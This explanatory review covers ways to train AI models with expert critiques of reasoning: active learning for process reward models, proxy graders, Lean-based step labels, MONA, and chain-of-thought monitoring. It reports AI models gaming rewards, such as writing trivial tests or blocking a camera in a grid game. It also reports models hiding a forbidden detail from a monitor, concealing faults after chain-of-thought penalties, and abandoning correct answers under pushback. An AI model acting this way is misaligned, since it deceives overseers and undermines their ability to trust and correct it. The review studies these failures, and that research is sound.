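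Lightman and colleagues then switched to active learning, in which the model being trained is used to help choose what people label next. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions per problem, kept mainly those with wrong final answers, and showed contractors the ones that the latest process reward model (PRM) had scored highest. If a high-scoring solution has a wrong answer, the PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in the right answer, but 74% of the steps were correct, so the labels still included many examples of sound reasoning.

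The researchers again used the large PRM as a stand-in expert to estimate how much active learning helped. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The large PRM labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward models on the labels. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

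If that factor held for human experts, the developer in the example above could label about 3,850 arguments instead of 10,000, and the bill at $250 an hour would drop from $6.4 million to $2.5 million. But the gain seems to have limits. The reward model trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the selector had taken a fifth of the pool and the selected solutions were less varied. Retraining the selector along the way made the process unstable and didn't improve the results.

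The method also depends on an answer key. Without one, the developer can't tell a convincing wrong argument from a right one unless an expert reads both. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, tested two other ways of choosing examples, using short stories. One picked the stories that a weak grader scored least consistently when asked repeatedly. The other picked those on which the grader and a stand-in expert disagreed most. Neither improved the grader more than random choice did.

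That doesn't contradict the result for PRM800K. Ye and Benton used the chosen stories only to write better grader instructions, which can hold five or ten examples, whereas Lightman and colleagues trained on thousands. The second method could hardly have saved any expert grading anyway, since the expert must grade the whole pool before anyone knows where the disagreements are.

### Teaching a reward model to imitate the expert

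Ye and Benton had more success getting extra use out of each critique. They trained a weaker model, the proxy, to imitate the expert's judgement and grade the enormous number of outputs that reinforcement learning produces.

1. The language model writes a batch of answers, and the expert writes a critique of each and gives it a score.
2. The developer fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the critiques and scores.
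3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores from the proxy.
4. After a few hundred steps, training stops.
5. The expert criticises fresh answers from the partly trained model, the developer updates the proxy, and training resumes.

Stopping training early matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The fresh critiques then train the proxy on the kinds of answer the model now writes, including those the proxy had scored too highly.

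In both experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. To set an upper limit, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of this gain recovered by each method that needed less expert grading.

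| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on smaller sets of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on larger sets of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

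Writing the expert's knowledge into a rubric took few samples but soon stopped helping. With stories, performance barely rose after the first revision of the rubric. With experiment plans, rubrics did no better than the instructions alone, probably because Haiku 4.5 could already judge the plans reasonably well. Adding a few graded examples to the proxy's instructions mostly failed too, though using a separate set of examples for each story topic worked as well as the rubrics. Only changing the proxy's parameters produced large gains.

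Even the least demanding version needs a lot of expert work. The ratios in the table imply about 150,000 graded stories for direct training, 50,000 for the full gain with a proxy and 7,500 for 80% of that gain. If a human expert took 15 minutes to read and critique each story, the work would take 37,500, 12,500 and 1,875 hours respectively. At Mercor's average rate, the 1,875 hours would cost about $208,000, which a developer might well pay. A developer couldn't start with far fewer stories, because fine-tuning on a small first batch made the proxy agree with the expert less than before, and it improved only after thousands of examples.

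Fresh critiques were worth collecting. In one test, Ye and Benton restarted the language model from scratch and trained it against proxies saved at different stages. The proxies trained on the second and third rounds of feedback recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, trained only on feedback about the untrained model's stories, did not.

### Whether the expert has to write anything

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score without the critique, using as many stories as the larger fine-tuning runs had. The language model over-optimised against this proxy within 200 training steps in every round, while proxies trained on full critiques remained reliable for 800 steps between updates. Each new batch of scores restored the score-only proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon broke down again.

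This is one of the clearest results in favour of written criticism, since the expert, the task and the amount of data were the same. But the two proxies also differ in how they judge. The one that learned from critiques writes a critique before it scores a story, while the score-only proxy outputs a number immediately. Reasoning before judging might account for part of the difference in results, as it did for Fan and colleagues' verifier in mathematics. Testing a proxy that learned only from scores but wrote its own critique first would show whether it does.

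Leaving out the scores instead of the comments did no harm. In another version, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's comments without the scores, had it write its own assessments using them, and trained it on those assessments. It recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as a proxy trained on both comments and scores. Human experts who find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to rate it out of 100 could perhaps leave out the rating.

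A developer would like to know in advance whether a proxy is good enough. Ye and Benton derive a rough test from the way reinforcement learning works:

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (R × A)

R is the expert's score for an answer, A is the proxy's score for that answer minus its average score for answers to the same prompt, and η is the size of the training step. Suppose the expert gives four stories 60, 50, 40 and 30. If the proxy rates the first two one point above average and the last two one point below, the average of R × A is (60 + 50 − 40 − 30) / 4, or 10, and training should help. If it rates the first and last one point above average and the middle two one point below, the average of R × A is zero, and training should achieve nothing.

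In practice, the formula usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, partly because a model can suddenly become incoherent or long-winded, which reasoning about small steps doesn't account for. Measuring the agreement between proxy and expert accurately also took about a thousand expert grades. In the rubric experiments, most of the expert's effort went into such checks rather than into teaching the proxy.

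The savings in expert time may not carry over to human experts. Claude, the stand-in expert, follows its grading instructions every time, while people get bored, and one Claude model may be easier for another to imitate than a person would be. Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. The same stand-in supplied the training signal and measured the result, so a model that learned its consistent mistakes would be scored as successful. It judged whole stories and plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether a proxy can learn to find the false step in an argument.

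### Helping the expert read faster

A model can also point experts to likely faults, leaving the decision to them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers also found signs that a model may detect a fault and leave it out of its critique.

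Two years later, McAleese and colleagues (2024) described CriticGPT, a critic for code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than the contractors did, though it reported some that weren't there. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

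Frontier models have since become useful critics of proofs, and Pandit and colleagues' results suggest how they could save experts time. Experts judged 158 of the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* to be flawed. GPT-5 rejected 148 of those, along with 6 of the 42 sound ones. If the developer only needed verdicts on whole proofs, experts could accept the model's rejections and read just the 46 solutions it passed, which would cut their work by about three-quarters. They would find errors in 10 of the 46.

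The saving would be smaller for step labels. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the first mistake, it identified the right step in 99 of the 158 flawed solutions. An expert would have to check all of its answers to find out which 99 were right. GPT-5 had also written some of the solutions, and the test contains an unusually high share of flawed ones.

A weak assistant would do more harm than good here because it fails to flag errors. GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of the wrong steps, and the weaker models generally marked nearly every step as correct. Experts who relied on such a model would read less of the reasoning and miss more errors. Specialised training on easier mathematics does not guarantee that a model can check harder problems. A PRM with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, the benchmark used by Fan and colleagues, but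 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

Pandit and colleagues let their annotators consult language models, but grading a solution still took an hour and a half. This kind of help is also hard to control. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. If specialists submit machine critiques without checking them, a developer would do better to buy those critiques directly than to pay a specialist's rate for them.

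### Labels from sampled continuations

Several methods need no step labels from experts. The oldest, Math-Shepherd, was introduced in 2023 and scores each step by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. A false step can therefore score well. In the five-step argument about the infinite sum, a model that continues from the false claim in step 3 will nearly always conclude that the sum is finite. That conclusion matches the answer key, so step 3 gets a nearly perfect score.

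The opposite error occurs on hard problems. Suppose the model can finish the solution from a sound step only 5% of the time. With eight continuations, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the step will probably score zero. More continuations reduce this error but not the first, because the model would keep recovering from the false step. Even eight continuations for each of the 93,000 steps in the cost example would require generating 744,000 partial solutions.

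The method doesn't require anyone to label steps, but someone must supply the right answers, so it can't be applied directly to proofs, where the conclusion is given, or to most of the questions on which expert judgement is scarce. Pandit and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning with PRMs has done only a little better than with outcome rewards. They attribute this to scoring steps by whether they could lead to a right answer rather than whether they are correct.

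### Labels from repeated machine checks

Shao and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek's verifier on experts' scores, later used it to label new proofs in the experts' place. The verifier wrote many independent critiques of each proof. When a critique reported a fault, the model checked the critique several times, and a majority of those checks decided whether the fault was real. If enough confirmed critiques gave the proof the lowest score it had received, that score became its label. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

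Repetition helps because a verifier may detect a mistake on one reading that it misses on most others. If it detects a flaw in 20% of readings, the chance that at least one of 16 readings detects it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one, so the majority vote can remove false alarms without removing too many real faults.

The arithmetic holds only if the readings are independent, and readings by one model are not. If the verifier hasn't learned that a theorem requires a certain condition, it will accept a proof that ignores the condition as readily on the sixteenth reading as on the first. The automated label will then be wrong even though the readings agree, and the next version of the verifier will learn from it. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgement, but experts had to make that comparison and would need to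 repeat it as the proofs become harder.

### Labels from a proof checker

In mathematics, a program called Lean can check reasoning in place of a language model. Lean is a proof assistant: it checks proofs written in its own formal language and accepts only steps that follow by exact rules. Most people and models write proofs in ordinary prose, which Lean can't read, but Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found a way to use its results to judge prose proofs.

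A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, received a theorem and wrote each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean. It got one attempt and saw no output from Lean, so it couldn't fix its mistakes before they were recorded. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

A formal step can also fail because of a notation error even when the mathematics is correct. A second language model call therefore reviews the error message to identify the kind of failure, and may correct the notation once. If Lean accepts the whole proof, the same reviewer checks that the prose matches the formal version.

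The result was 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, almost exactly the size of the project in the cost example. At *Hard2Verify*'s average time per solution, human experts would have needed about 27,000 hours to label them. Many of the theorems are easier than Olympiad problems, though, so the actual time might have been lower.

To find out whether the labels were any good, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, as a verifier on their proofs and, separately, on PRM800K's human labels. Both versions had 500 updates and the same reward:

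reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps rejected) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a proof without errors, the first part is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the multiplication, a verifier that gives every step of a flawed proof the same verdict usually gets zero for the first part. If a six-step proof goes wrong at step 5 and the verifier objects only to step 6, it has accepted all the correct steps and rejected half of the wrong ones, so its score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

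| Test | Untrained | Human labels (PRM800K) | Labels from Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: all steps labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| *Hard2Verify*: verdict on the whole solution | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench: first error, or none | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench: first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench: verdict on the whole proof | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

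The labels from Lean gave better results on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench is weaker evidence than the others, because its proofs come from the same models and procedure as the training data. But *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench use human experts' judgements of proofs, and the Lean labels led by more than nine points there.

The two training sets differ in content as well as in how they were labelled, so the comparison doesn't establish that Lean labels steps better than people do. PRM800K consists of GPT-4's solutions to problems with short answers, while the new set consists of proofs by much stronger models, and three of the tests where the new set did better involve proofs or open-ended solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain comes from the labels, because they didn't train on the same proofs with labels from another judge.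 Having mathematicians label a thousand of the proofs would separate the effect of the labels from that of the content, but it would take more expert time.

The loss on ProcessBench can probably also be explained by its solutions, which are short and resemble PRM800K's, and by how it labels errors. It counts a missing justification as an error only if the solution fails because of it, whereas Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before, so a verifier trained on Lean's verdicts may object too early. In a related run, the number of objections that came before the first error marked in the benchmark rose from 158 to 379 during training. That fits the explanation, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues haven't checked whether the early objections were justified. Mathematicians have to decide how much a proof may leave to the reader, which is a matter of convention, before anyone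 can call either set of labels wrong.

The trained verifier helped only modestly in selecting proofs. When it picked one of 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, the pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick and 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels. Large commercial models did better on *Hard2Verify* without any such training, scoring between 81.0 and 86.0. A developer might get more reliable verdicts by using one of them as the verifier, though at a higher cost per proof.

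### How many of Lean's labels are wrong?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect, so the negative labels were much less reliable than the positive ones.

A second audit traced much of the trouble to failures that have more to do with Lean's language than with the argument, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. Claude judged 77% to 93% of the steps flagged for these failures to be sound, depending on the type of failure, and the researchers removed those proofs from the training set. They kept the proofs whose first failure looked mathematical. But Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest groups of these, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequalities.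 If Claude was right, around four in ten of the negative labels in those groups are false.

The verifier improved anyway, so training evidently tolerates a good deal of such noise. The verifier might still have learned to reject sound steps that are awkward to write in Lean. The auditor was a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may miss the same errors.

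Human experts could estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample. If about 43% of the negative labels in a group are false, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 380 randomly chosen proofs. At *Hard2Verify*'s pace, including review, this would take roughly 970 hours and cost about $240,000 at $250 an hour. That is less than 4% of the cost of labelling 10,000 proofs by hand. The experts would have to work without seeing the machine's labels, unlike the physicians who reviewed *MedPRMBench*.

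Labels made for testing also stay useful longer than labels made for training one model. Pandit and colleagues used their 510 hours of expert work to compare 29 verifiers, and a year later the same labels showed that training on Lean's verdicts carried over to proofs that Lean had never checked. No program can check a whole argument in medicine, law or philosophy the way Lean checks a proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using software tests for code and simulators for science, which would leave experts to check only the parts of an argument that a machine can't.

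## What goes wrong when critiques are mistaken or the model learns to please the critic?

Some researchers favor feedback on reasoning for safety as well as accuracy. A model rewarded for results may get them by means nobody would approve of, and it has less to gain from doing so if the reward depends on reasoning that people understand and endorse. When OpenAI announced Lightman and colleagues' results in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, it suggested that feedback on each step might be both "more performant and more aligned" than feedback on outcomes, if the results held outside mathematics. Both benefits depend on the critics being right and on the model learning to reason well rather than to please them.

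### Why supervising reasoning might be safer

*The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, contrasts the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope with machine learning. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had no results from a similar telescope. In machine learning, training usually adjusts a system until some measured result improves, and nobody needs to know why it improved.

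A measured outcome only approximates what people want. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to improve the measured outcome by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. Ought proposes instead breaking tasks into steps that people understand and supervising those steps directly. If outcome measures play no part in training, the system gains nothing by gaming them. The approach would also suit tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as policy decisions and forecasts decades ahead.

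Labeling steps carries out only part of this plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun want every component of a system to have a role that people understand, with as little uninterpretable computation as possible. A language model may write five clear steps, but people can't follow the neural network computation that produced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that their approach would lose out to its competitors, because a developer can nearly always improve a system's score on a measure by training the whole system on that measure. Such training had already displaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. DeepSeek-R1's later success with answer-based rewards fits this worry.

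### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a reinforcement learning version of the idea at Google DeepMind and tested it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. (*Thoughts on process based supervision* treats it as a new name for process-based supervision, and traces that idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano.)

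Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the sum of all the rewards from that point on:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An early action therefore gets credit for whatever it makes possible later, including cheating. MONA considers only the present action:

r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but the training encourages a plan only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

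In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, and the program was scored on the share of tests it passed. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough ones and all the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the total reward is 0.69 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for writing tests. That reward is 0.09 in both cases, so training favours neither.

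The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. Their measured reward rose, but their programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

Both methods used the same reward for each step, so scoring the steps didn't prevent the cheating. The cheating stopped only when the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote its tests. Much process supervision lacks this separation. For example, Zhang and colleagues' medical training added step scores to a reward for the right final answer. A model could still be rewarded for reaching the answer through an unsound shortcut if its steps satisfied the rubric.

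In another experiment, a model had to summarise an application without mentioning a personal detail it was not allowed to use, and then make a decision from the summary. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the detail in ways that a monitor missed, but it did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. Each box earns 1 point, each move loses 0.01 points, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data for neural-network agents, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time and the one trained with MONA never did.

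For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge each step on its merits, not by its results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval, the model in training learned to pass on the forbidden detail again. Labels from sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's, have the same weakness because they score a step by where it leads.

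The form of the judgement matters less than its timing. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval of a step could come from human preferences, scores or other feedback, and in their experiments with language models it came from a language model. The safety argument is therefore a reason to judge steps before their results are known, but not a reason to prefer written criticism to a ranking of possible steps. It is a reason to use specialists only if their approval is more accurate.

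MONA may also reduce performance. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still improve on an expert. If the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do after each possible action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. But they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually detect and correct cheating.

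MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that only stores the expected outputs. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA also reinforces a plausible error within a step if the overseer believes it, such as the claim in step 3 of the infinite sum argument that positive terms that shrink towards zero always have a finite sum.

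### Three ways for a critique to be wrong

A critic can miss an error, report one that isn't there, or reject a sound step because it is unfamiliar, and each of these mistakes teaches the model something different.

If the critic misses the false rule in step 3, training reinforces it along with the correct steps, and the model will apply it to other sums. Checking only the final answer would have had the same effect, so a critic who misses errors behind right answers costs more than an answer check and provides no more information.

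Suppose the critic catches step 3 but also rejects step 2 because the terms never reach zero. Terms can shrink towards zero without reaching it, so step 2 is true. A model trained on this label becomes less likely to state a fact it needs in many other proofs. If the developer uses the critique to revise the answer, the revision may contain a pointless repair. If the model learns to write critiques, it may raise the same false objection to other proofs. Shao and colleagues address this kind of mistake with meta-verification, which scores the critique as well as the proof.

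A critic can also reject a good proof. To show that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is less than 2, a model might group the terms after the initial 1. The first two add up to less than 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. The next four add up to less than 4 × 1/16, or 1/4, and the next eight to less than 1/8. The whole sum is therefore less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 2. A critic who expects a comparison with 1/(1×2), 1/(2×3) and so on might dismiss the grouping as unjustified.

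This mistake is hard to notice because the model can still answer this question by the familiar method, so its accuracy may not change. But grouping is also a standard way to prove that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the model is now less likely to try it there. Uesato and colleagues' annotators were similarly biased towards the reference solution when they corrected steps. A second critic helps only if that critic knows the unfamiliar method.

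### How much error can training tolerate?

Random mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it. Suppose a critic accepts a wrong step with probability a and rejects a sound step with probability b, and the model earns 1 for an accepted step and 0 for a rejected one. On average, a sound step earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so

advantage of a sound step = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the advantage is 0.5, half of what a perfect critic would give. The developer needs more labels to detect the difference, but training still favours sound steps. The signal disappears only when a and b add up to 1.

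Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A critic who always rejects grouped proofs may be wrong about only 2% of all steps, but for those steps b is 1, so the advantage is −a. Collecting more labels from the same critic repeats the mistake.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, studied labels that, like Math-Shepherd's, could pass wrong steps and fail sound ones. They labelled about a million steps in mathematical solutions by sampling eight continuations from each step and counting the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. On a set of steps that people had also labelled, these labels matched the human ones only 66.5% of the time.

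Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the labels and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in four sets of tests. Its choices were right 71.5% of the time on average. The language model that wrote the solutions scored 72.7% when it wrote just one, always taking the most probable next token, so choosing among eight with the PRM gave worse results. A random choice among the eight would be a fairer baseline, though, and might have scored below 71.5%.

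The researchers then had another language model read the continuations and discount any that reached the right answer by correcting the step in question. The new labels agreed with people 69.3% of the time, only 2.8 points more than before. A PRM trained on them chose correctly 74.7% of the time. Removing one pattern of error seems to have helped far more than the small change in the overall error rate would suggest.

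Xie and colleagues then used the PRM to correct its own training labels. They replaced a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount, and trained the PRM again. Its choices were then right 75.9% of the time, almost the same as a simple vote among the eight solutions (75.8%). It improved much more at finding mistakes, with an average score of 57.4 out of 100 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for the PRM trained on the original labels. This correction helps only if the PRM is usually right when its score differs from a label. It could also erase correct but unusual judgements if applied to experts' labels.

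Xie and colleagues neither added errors deliberately nor trained a language model on the PRM's scores. Farquhar and colleagues tested known errors only in the grid game, where they added increasingly strong random noise to perfect approval. The noisier the approval, the more the agent had to consider future rewards to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a setting that gave good performance without cheating. But giving future rewards more weight also makes cheating more likely, so noisy approval probably leaves a narrower range of safe settings.

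Heath tried learned approval in the same game. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, since this run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiment had about a million. An agent that has learned very little won't cheat either, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also had to learn what cheating looks like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise it.

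None of these experiments raised the error rate of expert critiques until a language model stopped improving, so they don't establish a safe error rate. Results with imperfect labels also differ. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier improved even though many of its negative labels were probably false, while Xie and colleagues' first PRM, with about a third of its labels wrong, was a poor selector. A single threshold may not exist, because the damage depends on which steps the critic gets wrong.

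### Giving up a right answer

Mistaken criticism can also do harm after training, when a user objects to a correct answer. In several experiments on written critiques, the critic had seen the correct solution or actions. A model trained on such critiques rarely encounters one it should reject, so it could learn that criticism always means it was wrong.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to respond to criticism without giving in to it. They had a model answer a multiple-choice science question, replied to its answer, and had it answer again. Comparing both answers with the answer key gives four possible outcomes, each with its own reward:

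| Outcome | First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Robustness | Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Boundary | Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Sycophancy here means any switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which is broader than the usual sense of telling people what they want to hear. The "boundary" penalty is mild because it applies to questions that may be beyond the model's ability. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

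A reward based only on the final answer treats correction the same as robustness, and sycophancy the same as boundary. Using four separate rewards makes the model more cautious about changing its answer. For example, suppose that replacing a wrong answer produces the right one half the time. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, switching raises the expected reward when the original answer has less than a 33% chance of being right. With the four rewards, that threshold falls to about 26%.

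The critic in these experiments was a program, not an expert or a substitute for one. It chose replies at random from templates that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or supported it. The replies contained no scientific information, so the model had to re-examine its own reasoning rather than follow their tone.

Even a strong model, Qwen3-max, abandoned some right answers after such replies. Its accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. It corrected its answers to 4.7% of the questions but abandoned right answers to 7.0%, about one in seven of those it had first answered correctly. Xu and colleagues trained two smaller models from the same developer. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science.

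| Model | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 39.2% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 38.2% |
| 4 billion, with ReCrit | 37.9% | 19.1% | 5.5% | 51.5% |
| 9 billion parameters, untrained | 45.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| 9 billion, with ReCrit | 46.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Both models were far more accurate after the reply because they corrected many more answers. But they also abandoned more right answers on all three tests. In biology, the smaller model abandoned more than a quarter of the answers it had got right.

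The reward may not have caused that. The full system includes a separately trained language model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final answer. Without this stage, the larger model corrected 8.1% of answers and abandoned a right answer in only 1.7% of cases, fewer than before training. Its accuracy after the reply was 53.0%. Adding the stage increased both kinds of change. The training therefore seems to have made the larger model better at correcting itself and less likely to abandon right answers.

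Other training methods helped less. Rewarding only the final answer led the larger model to correct 3.9% of answers and abandon 3.7%, for almost no net gain. Training by imitation tended to increase both corrections and abandoned answers. With Critique-GRPO, which adds written critiques to GRPO, the larger model averaged 48.9% accuracy after the reply, compared with 53.0% for ReCrit without its extra stage.

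ReCrit needs an answer key, and it rewards only the answers. Suppose a model gives the five-step argument and a mathematician objects to step 3. If the model repairs the proof, its answer is still "finite" and its reward is 0.6, the same as if it had ignored the objection. Training a model to tell good objections from bad ones would require examples of both, each judged by an expert. Redwood Research's dataset of rated critiques has this form, although it covers arguments without settled conclusions.

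### Reasoning written for the grader

A chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. For example, a model is easier to catch faking a test result if it first writes that it plans to. Developers therefore monitor this text, and an obvious next step is to penalise incriminating thoughts during training.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for signs of a fault in its chain of thought can remove the signs without removing the fault. The model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does. After this training, a chain of thought that shows no fault is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before.

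The penalty may not have caused the concealment in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden detail, although the result looks like the same effect. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, the model was rewarded for mentioning the detail but still conveyed it covertly. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention it before training.

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought of its reasoning models, and on 29 September 2026 it recommended the same policy to other developers in guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environment. A grader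 can do this by judging the model's actions alone.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken its own rule against grading the chain of thought, because automated graders had read it in some training runs for recent models. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. The incident suggests that the chain of thought can still be useful as evidence after some grading, though OpenAI still expects that enough grading would do harm.

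A developer has to test for this loss, because a chain of thought that hides a fault can look like one with no fault to hide. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. These tests need tasks where the misbehaviour can be detected another way, such as from the model's actions.

These findings don't rule out expert critique of reasoning, because experts can grade the arguments a model writes for readers without grading its private chain of thought. Readers need a proof, a justified diagnosis or a legal opinion to be sound and clear. A private chain of thought, however, is useful to a monitor largely because training hasn't rewarded the model for making it look good. In the example of the infinite sum, a mathematician could criticise the proof the model submits, and the developer could keep graders from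 seeing the false starts that came before it.

In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues, each model's working was also the solution it submitted, so there was only one text to label. Current reasoning models have a private chain of thought separate from their answer, so a developer has to decide which text the step labels apply to. Applying them to the private chain of thought gives the most direct control over how the model reasons, but it risks making that text unreliable for monitoring.

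Graders who see only the submitted argument can check whether it is sound, but they learn little about the model's private chain of thought, because the model may have reached its conclusion another way. Training the model to write arguments that please graders could also change its chain of thought, even if no grader reads it, because the same parameters produce both.

A developer can also try to improve private reasoning by rewarding only its results. This worked for Fan and colleagues' verifier but eventually backfired with a weaker model. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to avoid rewards that depend entirely on results.
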